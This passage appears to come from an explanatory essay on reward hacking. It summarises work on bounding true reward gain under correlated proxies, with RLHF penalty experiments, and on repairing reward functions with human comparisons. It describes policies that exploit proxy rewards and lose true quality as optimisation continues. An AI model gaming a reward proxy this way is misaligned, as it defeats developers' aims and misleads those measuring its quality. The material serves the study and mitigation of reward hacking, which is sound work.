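Suppose ρ is 0.6, and training changes each response's probability by 50% for every standard deviation that its score lies above or below the average. (This works if no score is more than two standard deviations below it.) The proxy gain is then 0.5 and D is 0.25, so the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.17. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive another bound by finding the worst true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy:

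true gain ≥ ρ · (proxy gain) − √(1 − ρ²) · √(D − (proxy gain)²).

Here it gives 0.30, exactly the true gain. If another policy reached the same proxy gain by moving further, to a D of 1, both bounds would be negative and the policy might be worse than the reference policy.

To use either bound, developers need to know ρ, so they need trustworthy judgements of true quality for a sample of the reference policy's responses, but they don't need to know the true reward anywhere else. Neither bound covers behaviour that the reference policy never shows, and both become very weak for behaviour that it shows very rarely, because D is then very large.

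The guarantee also does not ensure an improvement. *Correlated Proxies* constructs cases in which a better policy exists but the paper's bound can never rise above zero. In one case, most of the variation in the proxy comes from which of two situations the policy faces. The policy cannot control this, just as a language model cannot choose its prompts. Measuring each score relative to the average for its prompt would avoid this problem.

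The paper's RLHF experiment used a larger reward model as the gold standard. The reference policy earned a gold reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. With the best penalty coefficients, a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and a chi-squared penalty to 16.94. These gains are small compared with the loss the penalties prevented. The experiment did not include a policy trained directly on the gold model, because enough optimisation could exploit that model too.

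### Repair until the policy stops changing

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2026) offers a guarantee for the repair cycle. Its method learns a correction to a human-written reward. In each round, people compare the current policy's behaviour with the reference policy's, and the method updates the correction to fit their choices. Where the reward already matches their choices, the method leaves it unchanged. Elsewhere, it tends to lower the reward for the rejected behaviour rather than raise it for the preferred one.

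They prove that if a round of repair leaves the policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. In such a round, the data already contain people's comparisons between everything the policy does and everything the reference policy does, and the repaired reward is consistent with all of them. Since the policy is the best possible one under that reward, the reward never ranks the reference policy's behaviour above the policy's own, so people's judgements can't either.

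The proof requires people to make no mistakes and to judge each course of action by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available. It also requires a training procedure that finds the best policy for each repaired reward, and comparisons of every possible pair of behaviours, which are infeasible for a language model. It does not show that the policy will ever stop changing. A developer who only wants to know whether the final policy beats the reference policy can ask people to compare the two directly.

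The experiments relaxed several of these conditions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated noisy preferences in four environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small grid world. In all four, the repaired rewards produced policies better than the reference policy, and repairing a reward took fewer comparisons than learning one from scratch. But performance eventually deteriorated when they trained policies for longer on the repaired insulin reward, so a reward that is safe for the policy that shaped it can still have exploits that more optimisation will find.

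Another of their theorems compares performance with the best possible policy, rather than the reference policy. It covers a version of the method, not used in these experiments, that also explores behaviour whose reward is still uncertain. Over T rounds, the total shortfall grows roughly with √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks roughly with 1/√T. A hundred times as many rounds would cut the average to about a tenth, and the loss from exploitation would fade even if the cycle never formally stopped. The theorem assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features developers already know, with only the weights left to learn. It therefore excludes the situation at the centre of Wang and Huang's argument, in which people care about a quality nobody has thought to measure.
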